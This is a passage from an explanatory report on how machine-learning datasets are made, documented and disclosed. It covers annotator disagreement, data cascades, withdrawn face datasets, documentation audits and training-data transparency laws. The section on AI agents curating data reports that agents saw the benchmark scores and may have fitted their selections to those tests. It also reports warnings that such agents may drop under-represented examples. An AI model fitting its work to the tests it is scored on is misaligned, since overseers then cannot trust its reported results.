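The objection that these statements expose their authors is more serious. Authors who belong to a stigmatised group have more to lose by saying so, and hostile readers may use the disclosure to dismiss their work without addressing it. Authors can limit the damage by stating only what bears on the study. Santy and colleagues also suggest publishing the statement after a paper's acceptance, so that anonymous reviewers don't see it. Neither measure helps when the most relevant fact is also the most private one. Annotators have even less protection, because an employer that collects such details could misuse them.

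A positionality statement can be useful without identifying what to change, just as a declaration of financial interests is. A record of decisions would be more useful. If the makers of a face dataset wrote down why they offered seven ethnicities and what alternatives they rejected, others could propose an eighth or argue against the whole list. Anderson's test also gives dataset makers direct advice that a biography can't, which is to find and change the parts of their procedure that make an unwelcome result impossible.

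### Keeping disagreement in the data

The usual alternative to majority voting is to publish every annotator's answer, or at least the share who chose each label. This need not imply that every answer is equally good, though sceptics worry that it amounts to such relativism. A record of three votes for "hateful" and two against shows how five people answered and leaves open who was right. Under both Haraway's and Anderson's arguments, some judgments can be better supported than others, and researchers can examine only the judgments that were recorded.

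The objection from noise is stronger, since some annotators click at random and all of them get tired. Dataset makers can partly separate noise from real opinion by showing people the same item twice. Someone who changes their answer was probably unsure or careless, while someone who gives the same unusual answer both times, and similar answers to similar items, probably means it. But repeating items costs money, and so does hiring more annotators. With five annotators per item, a group that makes up a fifth of the pool supplies one answer on average, which is too few to show what the group thinks. Getting five answers from that group would take about 25 annotators drawn at random, or deliberate recruitment. The expense is hard to justify for pictures of cats, so it makes sense to spend the money on items where people are likely to differ for good reasons.

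Munir and colleagues report that many AI teams resist diverse pools of annotators because they fear that subjectivity will make their models less reproducible. Publishing individual answers should, if anything, improve reproducibility, because anyone can then calculate the majority labels, which don't preserve the individual answers. However, a long series of answers combined with age, religion and country might identify an annotator.

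Even with a record of disagreement, someone still has to decide whether a website removes a comment or leaves it up. In jury learning, the developer who selects the jury has much of the power that the majority had before. But the selection is explicit, so a user whose comment is removed can ask who sat on the jury and argue that it should have included someone else.

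## Why data work ranks below model work

Data work includes collecting, labelling, correcting and sometimes withdrawing a dataset, while model work is work on the algorithms. Dataset makers usually get little credit for the time they spend recruiting 25 annotators instead of five, keeping every answer, or writing down why a form offers seven ethnicities. The counts of vision papers from 2021 gave mixed evidence that the field ranks model work higher. Interviews give better evidence and also suggest reasons for the ranking.

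### What the field rewards

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of the subject, takes its title from a remark by a practitioner in Indian healthcare. Interviewees said that papers on new models brought citations, which helped them compete for jobs and research placements. Improvements to data were hard to reward because they were hard to track. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good collection and labelling, particularly in India and in East and West Africa. Some teams tuned their models to impress clients at demonstrations. Many people had never learned how to collect data because their university courses had mostly used clean, ready-made data.

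Leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score, also favor model work. Everyone uses the same dataset, so only changes to the model can raise a score. Someone who corrects wrong labels in the test set gains no place in the ranking and makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. *DataComp* reversed this arrangement by keeping the model the same and letting teams compete on the data, but teams still score points only for making the model more accurate, not for getting permission to use the data.

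A better algorithm can help thousands of projects, while a set of eye scans from one region helps a few. That is a fair reason to value a good algorithm highly, but it doesn't explain why fields that depend on eye scans also neglect them. Some data work does earn prestige, but the prestige seems to go to launching a widely used benchmark, much less to maintaining one, and hardly at all to labelling. ImageNet made its leaders famous because many researchers competed on it, but the 50,000 people who checked its labels did not become famous, and despite the dataset's fame, its person categories weren't cleaned up for a decade.

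### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners by video between May and July 2020. Twenty-three were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in East and West Africa. All applied AI in areas where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, such as cancer diagnosis, lending, farming and wildlife protection.

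The researchers use "data cascade" to mean a series of harmful effects that begins with a problem in the data and gets worse as later work builds on it. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The 92% is a share of people, so it doesn't show what share of AI projects have cascades. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of people, some of whom appear in more than one row.

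| Source of the cascade | India (23 people) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) | All (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy conditions in the physical world | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Cascades surface late because the usual tests can't detect them. A team that collects tidy pictures under controlled conditions also tests its model on them, so the model scores well. Once a clinic starts using the model, a drop of oil or water may blur a picture, and the model may mistake the blur for cancer. Some cascades took two to three years to appear, and by then the team could only collect new data, switch to another source or give up.

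A cascade can also make later data worse. One interviewee's team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and did not learn that most attacks were missing from its data until patrollers disputed the predictions. In a hypothetical example, poachers attack 100 times near a river and 100 times deep in a forest, but patrollers record 80 of the river attacks and 10 of the forest attacks. A model trained on these records predicts that the river is eight times as dangerous. Records held back for testing have the same ratio, so testing does not reveal the error. If managers then move patrols to the river, the next year's records will be skewed even further toward it.

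Sambasivan and colleagues argue that most cascades are avoidable and result from undervaluing data. The interviews support the first claim fairly well, since a few teams avoided cascades by monitoring their sources or involving experts early. One team took such detailed field notes that it was later able to save a large part of a dataset using the recorded time of a lunch break.

It is harder to show that the low status of data work causes cascades. The researchers had no comparison group of teams whose employers rewarded data work, recruited partly through personal contacts, and relied on what people told them because the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. Some cascades also start with physical events, such as wind moving a traffic camera, although owners who respect data work might check the camera more often. The most direct evidence for the researchers' explanation is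 that 17 of the 53 participants described cascades caused by conflicting rewards.

### The people who collect and label

Those 17 cases mostly involved people outside the AI team, such as nurses, farmers and patrollers, who had to collect data on top of their ordinary jobs, often without adequate extra pay. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month (about $40) whether or not the data was good, and eventually stopped trying. In a few projects, field workers made up data. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind. Training and feedback worked better in at least one project, where the data improved once workers could see its quality as they entered it.

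*The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) covers the same work from the manager's side, drawing on accounts from nineteen practitioners with experience in South Korea or the United States. Almost all agreed that annotators largely determine how good the data is. Some found that overworked annotators became less consistent, and one motivated annotators by explaining which service would use their labels. Even so, cost sometimes took priority over quality. One practitioner had cut the number of label types to speed up production, knowing that the labels would describe reality less well.

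The interviews also help explain why data work is hard to reward. Practitioners relied on experience they couldn't easily put into words and on long sessions looking at data. One went through images one at a time to choose the test set. None could reliably predict how a change to the data would affect the model. A manager deciding on promotions can see that a new model scores two points higher, but has no comparable figure for a day spent looking at images. The researchers worked at an AI company and recruited all 19 practitioners through personal, school and developer networks, so the study describes the relationship between managers and annotators only from the managers' side.

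For the Lund University doctoral thesis *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) followed the making of one benchmark online for 14 months, interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine-learning practitioners, and read the project's forum and code records. Nearly a thousand people in many countries had worn cameras to film their daily lives for the benchmark. To decide what counts as daily life, its makers started from an American government survey that classes cooking breakfast as a household activity, never as childcare.

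The list didn't fit everyone. One of the dataset's experts asked volunteers about their hobbies and routines, added rock climbing when somebody mentioned it, and tried to keep cycling from taking up too many hours. Engdahl calls such negotiation "alignment work" (unrelated to aligning AI with human values) and argues that standards depend on it, though it is less visible than they are. In this project the universities recruited volunteers and reviewed the ethics, while a company handled the annotation. Engdahl describes annotation in general as low-paid, crowdsourced and made invisible. The thesis is good evidence of how much skill goes into a dataset that its makers describe as capturing life "in the wild", but it covers only one project, which was unusually well staffed.

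### Two withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Upkeep ranks lowest of all, and its neglect is easiest to see when makers withdraw a dataset. MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, surveillance-style footage from Duke University, went offline in April 2019 after an outside investigation criticised them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), or datasets and models derived from these three.

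In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in work published in 2020. That scales up to roughly 275 and 370 uses in the year after the withdrawal. Some of this research must have begun before April 2019, but probably not most of it. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they couldn't find every derivative.

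| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still on two public file-sharing or archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Explanation | Microsoft told a reporter that "the research challenge is over" | One maker apologised for breaking ethics-board rules, but not through official channels |

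Most of the continued use was of derivatives, which can serve purposes the original makers never had in mind. DukeMTMC's makers said they had never worked on face recognition, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP. The dataset's most popular derivative was a cropped version for recognising the same person on different cameras, a task that critics associate with surveillance. During the pandemic, other researchers added masks to the faces in LFW to train software that recognises people who cover their faces.

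The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M even removed one restraint on copying it, because its licence, which forbade redistribution and commercial use, disappeared from the web along with the official site. Of 21 repositories that offered models trained on the data, 18 used licences that allow commercial use. It is legally unclear whether the original terms bind a trained model, and a company that would not risk training on the faces itself can download a model already trained on them.

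*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that still used MS-Celeb-1M by December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. Use of the dataset may really have declined, but part of the drop could come from the change in method, because the later team searched for the dataset's name while Peng and colleagues looked for particular types of trained model.

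Peng and colleagues describe what good stewardship would have involved. The dataset's makers would have said publicly that nobody should use the data and why, and kept that notice and the licence online after removing the images. The licence would have stated whether it covered trained models and required anyone making a derivative to pass on the terms or ask permission. For risky data, the makers would have reviewed each request for access. Conferences would have asked authors to check that their datasets had not been withdrawn. These steps would not stop a malicious user, but they would reach researchers who had not heard about the withdrawal. Much of this is also cheap, such as keeping a notice on a web page.

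Monitoring how people use a dataset after its release takes the most effort, and for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), no amount of care at the start could have replaced it. LFW came out in 2007, when face recognition was too inaccurate to sell. The best system in 2010 was right 84.5% of the time on LFW's easiest task, and by 2021 the figure was 99.9%. Only 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, 12 years after the release, LFW's makers posted a warning against using it to approve commercial systems.

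Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that a duty of stewardship might discourage people from creating datasets, since the work already earns little credit. An independent steward could take over the duty, but *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* doubts that it would easily find funding or recognition. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* instead suggests giving the role to a proposed public service for academic AI researchers. A shared host is promising because it can post one notice where every user will see it, though it can't recall copies kept elsewhere.

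### Whether its standing has risen

NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Longjohn and colleagues list it, along with a journal for data-centred research, among the attempts to give data work peer-reviewed recognition. The track has certainly made some of this work easier to publish, including the study by Peng and colleagues, which appeared in its first year. But it only partly addresses the earlier complaint by Sambasivan and colleagues that conferences relegated datasets to side tracks. It gives dataset papers reviewers who know the subject, but a hiring committee may still value a paper in the main programme more.

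The track also rewards releasing a dataset much more than maintaining it for years afterwards. In 2022 it gave one of its outstanding-paper awards to LAION-5B, about a year before Thiel reported the abuse images. The award recognised a real achievement, but it shows that a dataset can earn prestige for its size as easily as for the care taken in making it. Peng and colleagues suggest letting researchers submit a plan for a dataset before they collect any data. Reviewers could then object to a missing consent procedure while it is still easy to add one, and the makers would know in advance that careful work would count.

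The market also values data highly. In 2021 the labelling company Scale AI published *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades*, which used the researchers' argument as a reason to invest in better data. Scale stood to profit from that investment. Four years later Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company. That was a high price for work that practitioners had called undervalued, but it doesn't necessarily mean better pay or standing for the people who label data.

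The commercial value of data doesn't necessarily lead companies to handle it with care. Buyers pay for data that improves a model, so they have good reason to want accurate labels, but less reason to want the consent of the people pictured or a plan for withdrawing the data later. Most leading companies keep their quality filters secret. They may want to protect a valuable dataset from competitors, or to avoid giving copyright holders grounds to sue. Some secret datasets may be very well made, but outsiders can't tell, so the teams that made them can't earn a public reputation for their work.

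### Datasets that AI agents assemble

Companies and researchers can now give part of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several general coding agents. Each agent chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about pictures. It wrote a selection program, saw how the resulting model scored on eight benchmarks, and tried again, ten times in all. The model and training method stayed the same.

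| Training data | Average score | Share of the gain from using the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| None from the pool | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 chosen by a published method (ICONS) | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with open instructions | 33.7 | 59% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code when it had to adapt published methods | 34.0 | 63% |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

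The agents did about as well as methods that specialists had designed, and ran the whole process with very few crashes. Part of their margin over random choice comes from counting the best of ten attempts, so a fairer comparison is the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. The agents also saw scores on the benchmarks that the researchers later reported, so they may have fitted their choices to those tests. The researchers checked for copied test questions, but that check would not reveal this kind of fitting.

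With open instructions, Claude Code mostly adjusted how many examples to take from each source, and only 27% of its attempts tried a new kind of method. When it had to choose a published method each time and adapt it, that share rose to 67%, and its best session reached 34.9. The winning program favoured examples that were hard for the model but dropped the very hardest as probable noise. That rule works well on these benchmarks, but it could also drop examples in a dialect that was rare in the model's training data. Stronger agents have come out since, and may need less prompting to try new kinds of method.

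Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove under-represented examples, amplify biases or aim at narrow tests. They advise treating an agent's dataset as a candidate for "human or programmatic review" and keeping some tests separate. Because the review can be programmatic, a team could follow this advice without any person looking at the data.

Zhang and Feng (2026), in *CuratorMAS*, use a group of agents to clean a dataset. One agent examines the files, another searches the web for suitable quality standards, others measure the data against them, and another decides what to delete. They tested the system on 3,000 small photographs, 39.67% of which had wrong labels. It deleted 1,543 photographs, and only 3.64% of the remaining labels were wrong. Image classifiers trained on the cleaned set improved by about six points on average.

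But 406 of the deleted photographs had correct labels, more than a fifth of all the correctly labeled photographs. Zhang and Feng don't report what these had in common. The system found just over half of the wrong labels on news articles. In a test with deliberately damaged product reviews, its precision varied widely between runs at one of the three levels of damage. Zhang and Feng's only advice on human review is that teams should balance automatic filtering against the budget for it.

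That budget could be small. At ten seconds each, a person could check the 1,543 deleted photographs in a little over four hours, about half the time needed for all 3,000. A perfect reviewer would restore the 406 good ones, leaving 1,863 photographs, 2.8% of them wrongly labelled. Used this way, the agents give people more time for judgment. Nobody could check every deletion from a dataset of billions, but checking a random sample of 1,000 would give the share of wrong deletions to within about three percentage points, and might reveal whether they came mostly from one group or place.

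An agent can clean the labels on pictures of cats and lorries, where a label is usually right or wrong. But if the labels record whether comments are hateful, an agent that looks for "noise" may delete the minority's answers, and a reviewer from the majority may agree with every deletion. People could also lose the skill of recognising bad data. The practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed had learned it by looking at a lot of bad data, and a newcomer who sees only an agent's summary will have less chance to learn.

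Agents leave better records than most people who make datasets have. Kang and colleagues' system saves every selection program and its result, and Zhang and Feng's logs which rule led to each deletion. An employer or a conference could ask for these records along with a person's assessment of a sample of them, which would give the reviewer evidence of their work.

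## Documentation and disclosure laws

Better documentation is the best-known remedy for careless dataset-making, and legislators have begun to require it. It can serve three purposes. A team that has to write down its choices may reconsider them while it can still change them. Other people can find out whether the dataset suits their task. Outsiders, including those whose pictures or words are in the data, can find grounds to object. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) calls this a means of recourse. These purposes can conflict. A long form may make a team think but discourage readers, and an admission that helps people object may also help them sue.

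### Four kinds of document

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, where every capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The datasheet has about fifty questions on why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is and isn't good for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues recommend that makers read all the questions before collecting any data and answer each at the relevant stage. They oppose automating the answers because they mainly want makers to reflect.

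Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. Fear of liability also influenced the design of datasheets. On lawyers' advice, the researchers replaced questions about compliance with factual ones, such as whether people were told that their data was being collected.

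Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a form for documenting language data, in the same year. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), dataset makers use the form to explain why they chose their sources, which variety of a language the data contains, and who the speakers and annotators were. *DaN+* (2021), a set of Danish texts, includes a data statement. It describes the annotators as three students and an academic, aged 25 to 40, White European, with Danish or German as their native language. For the people who wrote the social-media posts, it lists gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status as unknown. A team that scrapes text can't ask the writers for these details, so a data statement can only record that they are missing.

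Data cards are shorter than datasheets. Google researchers released an early one, which Gebru and colleagues describe as a lightweight datasheet. *Data Cards* (2022) develops the idea into templates that teams can adapt. As evidence that the cards work, it offers two case studies, which it calls "qualitative and anecdotal".

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, ask for the most. They treat making a dataset as engineering and want a separate document, with a named owner, for each of five stages:

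- A requirements specification states who needs the data and for what, and whether they need it at all.
- A design document sets out the plan, its assumptions and the alternatives that the team considered.
- An implementation diary records why people did things as they did, and what surprised them, while the work is going on.
- A testing report gives the evidence that the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use.
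- A maintenance plan explains how somebody will find and fix errors and outdated material.

The table compares the four proposals.

| Form | Main readers | When people write it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Makers and users of any dataset | In stages, from before collection to release | Broad coverage, including consent and upkeep |
| Data statement | Users of language data | Preferably while making the dataset | Who spoke or wrote, and who labelled |
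| Data card | Product teams and other users | Throughout the dataset's life | A shorter summary that teams can adapt |
| Lifecycle documents | The team, reviewers and auditors | At each of five stages | Reasons, rejected options and named owners |

### One question, answered well and badly

Gebru and colleagues tested their form on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of news photographs. One question on the form is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as by age or gender, and if so, how it identifies them and what proportion of the dataset each makes up.

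Their answer is good. Men make up 77.5% of the people in LFW, White people 83.5%, and people aged 20 or under only 1.57%. These figures describe perceived gender and race, because they come from a later study in which three crowdworkers labelled each picture. Anyone who wants to recognise teenagers can see from them that LFW is the wrong dataset. A poor answer, invented here for comparison, would be "Yes, the dataset covers a diverse range of ages, genders and ethnicities", which could describe almost any collection of faces and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

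Other answers in the same datasheet are weaker. Gebru and colleagues wrote it more than ten years after LFW's release, using published sources, and could only put "Unknown" when asked whether anyone had carried out an ethical review. Asked whether the data might be sensitive, for example by revealing ethnic origin or biometric details, they replied that it contains nothing confidential because it all came from the news. That answers a different question, since a named face is biometric whether or not a newspaper has printed it. They also give the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. (The first is correct, because 1,680 people have several pictures and 4,069 have one.)

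Gebru and colleagues, who invented the datasheet, made such mistakes with a dataset they chose for its exemplary documentation, and a busy team will probably make more. They warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so someone still has to check the datasheet against the data.

### How well people fill in the forms

The largest audit covers Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and can describe each one on a card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with anything on it, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

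Most people who download a dataset therefore get some documentation with it. Good documentation may attract users, but popularity may also lead people to write better documentation, and the study can't separate the two. The study used software to check for text under section headings, so it counted a section with one useless sentence as complete.

On the 100 most popular cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70% of the words, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1%.

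Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) judged quality by hand in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, using 18 criteria adapted from the standards of archivists and librarians, who have long experience of keeping records usable. In an earlier assessment of 25 datasets, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), they had found the standards hard to transfer, partly because machine learning and data curation use the same terms to mean different things. The later study brought the total to 60 datasets, all published in the NeurIPS datasets track between 2021 and 2023.

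In the last round of 30 datasets, the best-documented one met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%, about 7 of the 18. Documentation was weakest on environmental footprint, ethics, data management, and how the data's origins limit what it represents. The reviewers agreed closely, with a median agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could change their marks after discussing disagreements, which the researchers say made the scores more consistent.

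Hutiri and colleagues also found gaps when they audited the documentation of 114 datasets of human voices, with little on consent or privacy in scraped collections. Nearly all the makers described how useful their data was for training or testing models. Among the ethical categories, only ownership and licensing appeared in more than half the documentation, and merely mentioning a licence was enough to count. Very few makers reported an independent ethics review.

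In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) add that reporting on annotators' demographics remains sparse, as it was in the 2021 counts of vision papers. Across these audits, dataset makers usually supply what a user needs to load the data and train a model, but often omit what an outsider would need to object to the dataset. None of the audits measured whether filling in a form had led a team to change its dataset, so there is little evidence on whether documentation has that effect.

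### Whether conference rules help

Winata and colleagues compared leading conferences' rules for datasets. NeurIPS has the most demanding rules, while the main computer-vision conferences neither require datasheets nor actively encourage them. Of the conferences examined, the vision conference CVPR had the lowest share of dataset papers that described annotation guidelines and quality checks.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 papers from the NeurIPS track with papers in journals that publish scientific datasets. Limits on how far the data would generalise appeared in 65% of the NeurIPS papers and 8% of the journal papers, and social concerns appeared in 58% and 12%. These differences suggest that asking for this information leads more papers to include it, but they don't prove it, because the journals also have different subjects and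 readers.

NeurIPS tightened its rules in 2025 by requiring Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of that year's 497 papers in the track had a retrievable Croissant file. Of the 425 papers with a public address for a dataset, 423 had a file, compared with 3 of the 72 papers without one.

That is nearly perfect compliance, but only with the easiest part of documentation. Hosting sites can generate much of a Croissant file automatically, and listing a dataset's columns doesn't require anyone to think about consent. An extension to the format has 20 fields on responsible AI, which Hutiri and colleagues say people have to fill in with ordinary text.

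Winata and colleagues want to automate more. They argue that open-ended answers can't be measured, and propose a ten-dimension scoring scheme that a language model can apply to a paper. Their own experience partly supports this. Experts scored 100 NeurIPS papers and other experts checked the results, but when the team re-examined a set of 100 annotations with a model's help, 26% were still wrong. However, scoring what a paper reports can't show whether the report is true, and a team that lets software write its answers loses the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

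They also found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers were about equally likely to describe their annotation guidelines. They think this suggests that the conference's policy affects everyone who submits. It could equally mean that reviewers give these descriptions little weight when deciding what to accept. In that case, authors who fill in the form have little reason to do it well.

### What California and the European Union require

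Academic rules don't apply to companies that publish no dataset paper. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data in 2020 but nothing comparable for GPT-4. Developers became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

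California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and rough number of examples, when the developers collected the data and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic (software-generated) data, and explain how the datasets serve the system's aims and why they cleaned or modified them.

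The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following an official template. They must name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies, and describe how they handled sites that had opted out. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission began enforcement on 2 August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

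A disclosure law may reveal little about training data, as OpenAI's statement for California shows. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. OpenAI had disclosed far more about GPT-3, when no law required it to.

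OpenAI's vagueness is not unusual. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. According to Orr, companies disclosed especially little about the data's characteristics and how they had acquired it. The index came out just before the Californian law took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging what the law changes.

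Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data disclosure laws with rules on food labels and identify three gaps. A law may not require the information needed for its purpose, it may go unenforced, or it may give people accurate information that changes nothing. Enforcement is harder for data than for food because an inspector can buy a box of cereal and send it to a laboratory, but can't buy a closed training dataset. A regulator would need access to the company's records to check whether its summary of the data was true.

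### The xAI case

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the California law in federal court. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing the company to give up trade secrets, and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026. The company was appealing as of late October, Orr reports.

Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* argues for the law and compares its disclosures to the ingredient list on a breakfast cereal. It warns that if xAI wins, any similar act of Congress would be open to the same challenge.

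The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the law requires. A statement as general as OpenAI's would tell a competitor almost nothing, but a list of every source, with the proportions and filters, would give away expensive research. Food law makes a similar distinction, requiring manufacturers to name most ingredients but letting them keep the recipe secret. The names of public websites are more like ingredients, since any competitor can visit the same sites, while the proportions and filters are more like the recipe.

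Lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their data sources, because a precise list may be used as evidence against them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Gebru and colleagues had warned about legal risk when datasheets were still voluntary, and the sums at stake are now far larger.

### Whether disclosures reveal the wrong things

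Orr, who carried out the interviews with dataset creators described earlier together with Crawford, thinks that more detailed lists would not solve the problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about collecting and processing data determine whose work a dataset includes and who bears the harm.
2. A list of contents doesn't reveal those decisions or the reasons for them.
3. Makers improvise and revise as they go, but afterwards they describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps.
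4. Readers therefore can't see that a decision could have gone differently, which makes it hard to contest.

Orr concludes that disclosure will not produce meaningful accountability until it covers how datasets are made and why they are made that way. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or which pages they copy first. A list of the websites they copied wouldn't explain why a small town's forum was missing.

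The interviews support the third step. The makers of the IKEA furniture dataset left it with more men than women because they lacked the time and money to balance it. A datasheet could report the proportions accurately without giving that reason, and a reader might then assume the makers chose the imbalance to suit the task.

The second step is true of the existing summaries, but not of every document written afterwards. The GPT-3 and Pile papers, for example, both explain why their quality filters are as strict as they are. California's law also requires developers to say why they cleaned their data. But "to improve quality" seems to satisfy this requirement, and the law doesn't make a developer define quality or name the alternatives it rejected.

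Orr's conclusion goes too far if it means that knowing a dataset's contents achieves little. Thiel found links to abuse images in LAION-5B by examining its contents, and LAION removed them without anyone needing to know why they had got in. In the Anthropic case, the authors' claim rested on where the company had obtained its copies, not on its motives. Reasons matter more for judging whether a team was careless and for preventing the next mistake. For example, C4's makers could not have fixed their word blocklist if critics had known only that pages in African American English were scarce, and not which rule had removed them.

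Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* makes a more modest case for partial disclosure. It argues that minimal information about which sources went into which dataset isn't enough for full accountability, but that other forms of regulation can't work without it. The EU's list of domains provides this kind of minimal information. A newspaper that finds its address on the list can ask for payment or block the crawler. But the list omits the 90% of domains that supplied the least data, so the owner of a small site usually can't learn from it whether their site was used. A novelist whose book someone else copied onto a large site can't learn from the list that the book was used, either.

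The implementation diary that Hutchinson and colleagues proposed would address Orr's objection more directly, because people write it before they know how the project will turn out. But it would also be unusually useful to an opposing lawyer, and an engineer who expects a court to read it may write less or discuss awkward decisions by telephone. Companies also have their strongest claim to secrecy over the reasons for their decisions, since an explanation of why one filter worked better than another is valuable research. Publishing summaries of sources while giving a regulator or auditor confidential access to the diary would avoid much of this conflict. The public would have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

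### Searching the data itself

Some developers let people search the training data to check whether it contains a particular text, which no summary can tell them. The basic tool is an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the documents containing each word, so the software doesn't have to read the whole collection for each search.

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built such an index for Apertus, an openly documented language model developed in Switzerland. It covers 8.6 trillion of the model's 15.2 trillion training tokens. Dodge and colleagues had earlier indexed C4, which has 156 billion tokens. Another tool, Infinigram, covers collections of up to 4.6 trillion tokens and returns results in milliseconds, but it finds only exact matches. The Apertus index also handles near matches and combinations of terms, so it can find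 misspelt names.

The size is manageable with good equipment. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues estimate that their storage system could take in at most about 10,000 documents a second. At that speed, building the whole index would take around ten days if documents average 1,000 tokens. But they used a national supercomputer, which a volunteer group couldn't easily do.

They tested the index with slurs, obscenities and the names of dangerous chemicals in several languages. One of their word lists was the public list that C4's makers had used to delete pages. Unlike a blocklist, a search lets a person read a word in context before deciding whether the page is harmful.

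Making a dataset searchable can endanger the people in it, because an index that helps someone find their own address also helps a stalker find it. Apertus' developers replaced the email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers they detected with anonymous markers, but software can't remove every identifying detail from trillions of words.

Companies that keep their data secret could offer a narrower form of disclosure. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention Data Portraits, a tool that checks whether a passage is probably in a dataset without storing the full text. An author could submit a paragraph and get a yes or no, while the rest of the dataset stayed hidden. The company would have to limit the number of queries, or a competitor could submit millions of pages and work out the sources. It would also have to let someone verify that the tool covered all the data.

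For now, outsiders mostly study the datasets they can access. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that the Washington Post analysed C4 because it couldn't examine the data behind ChatGPT. A public dataset is a useful substitute only to the extent that it resembles the hidden data, which outsiders can't check.

Even a complete index of a dataset covers only what its makers kept. Dodge and colleagues could identify the pages that C4's word blocklist had removed because Common Crawl's original pages and C4's filtering rules were both public. Searching C4 alone would not have revealed those pages.

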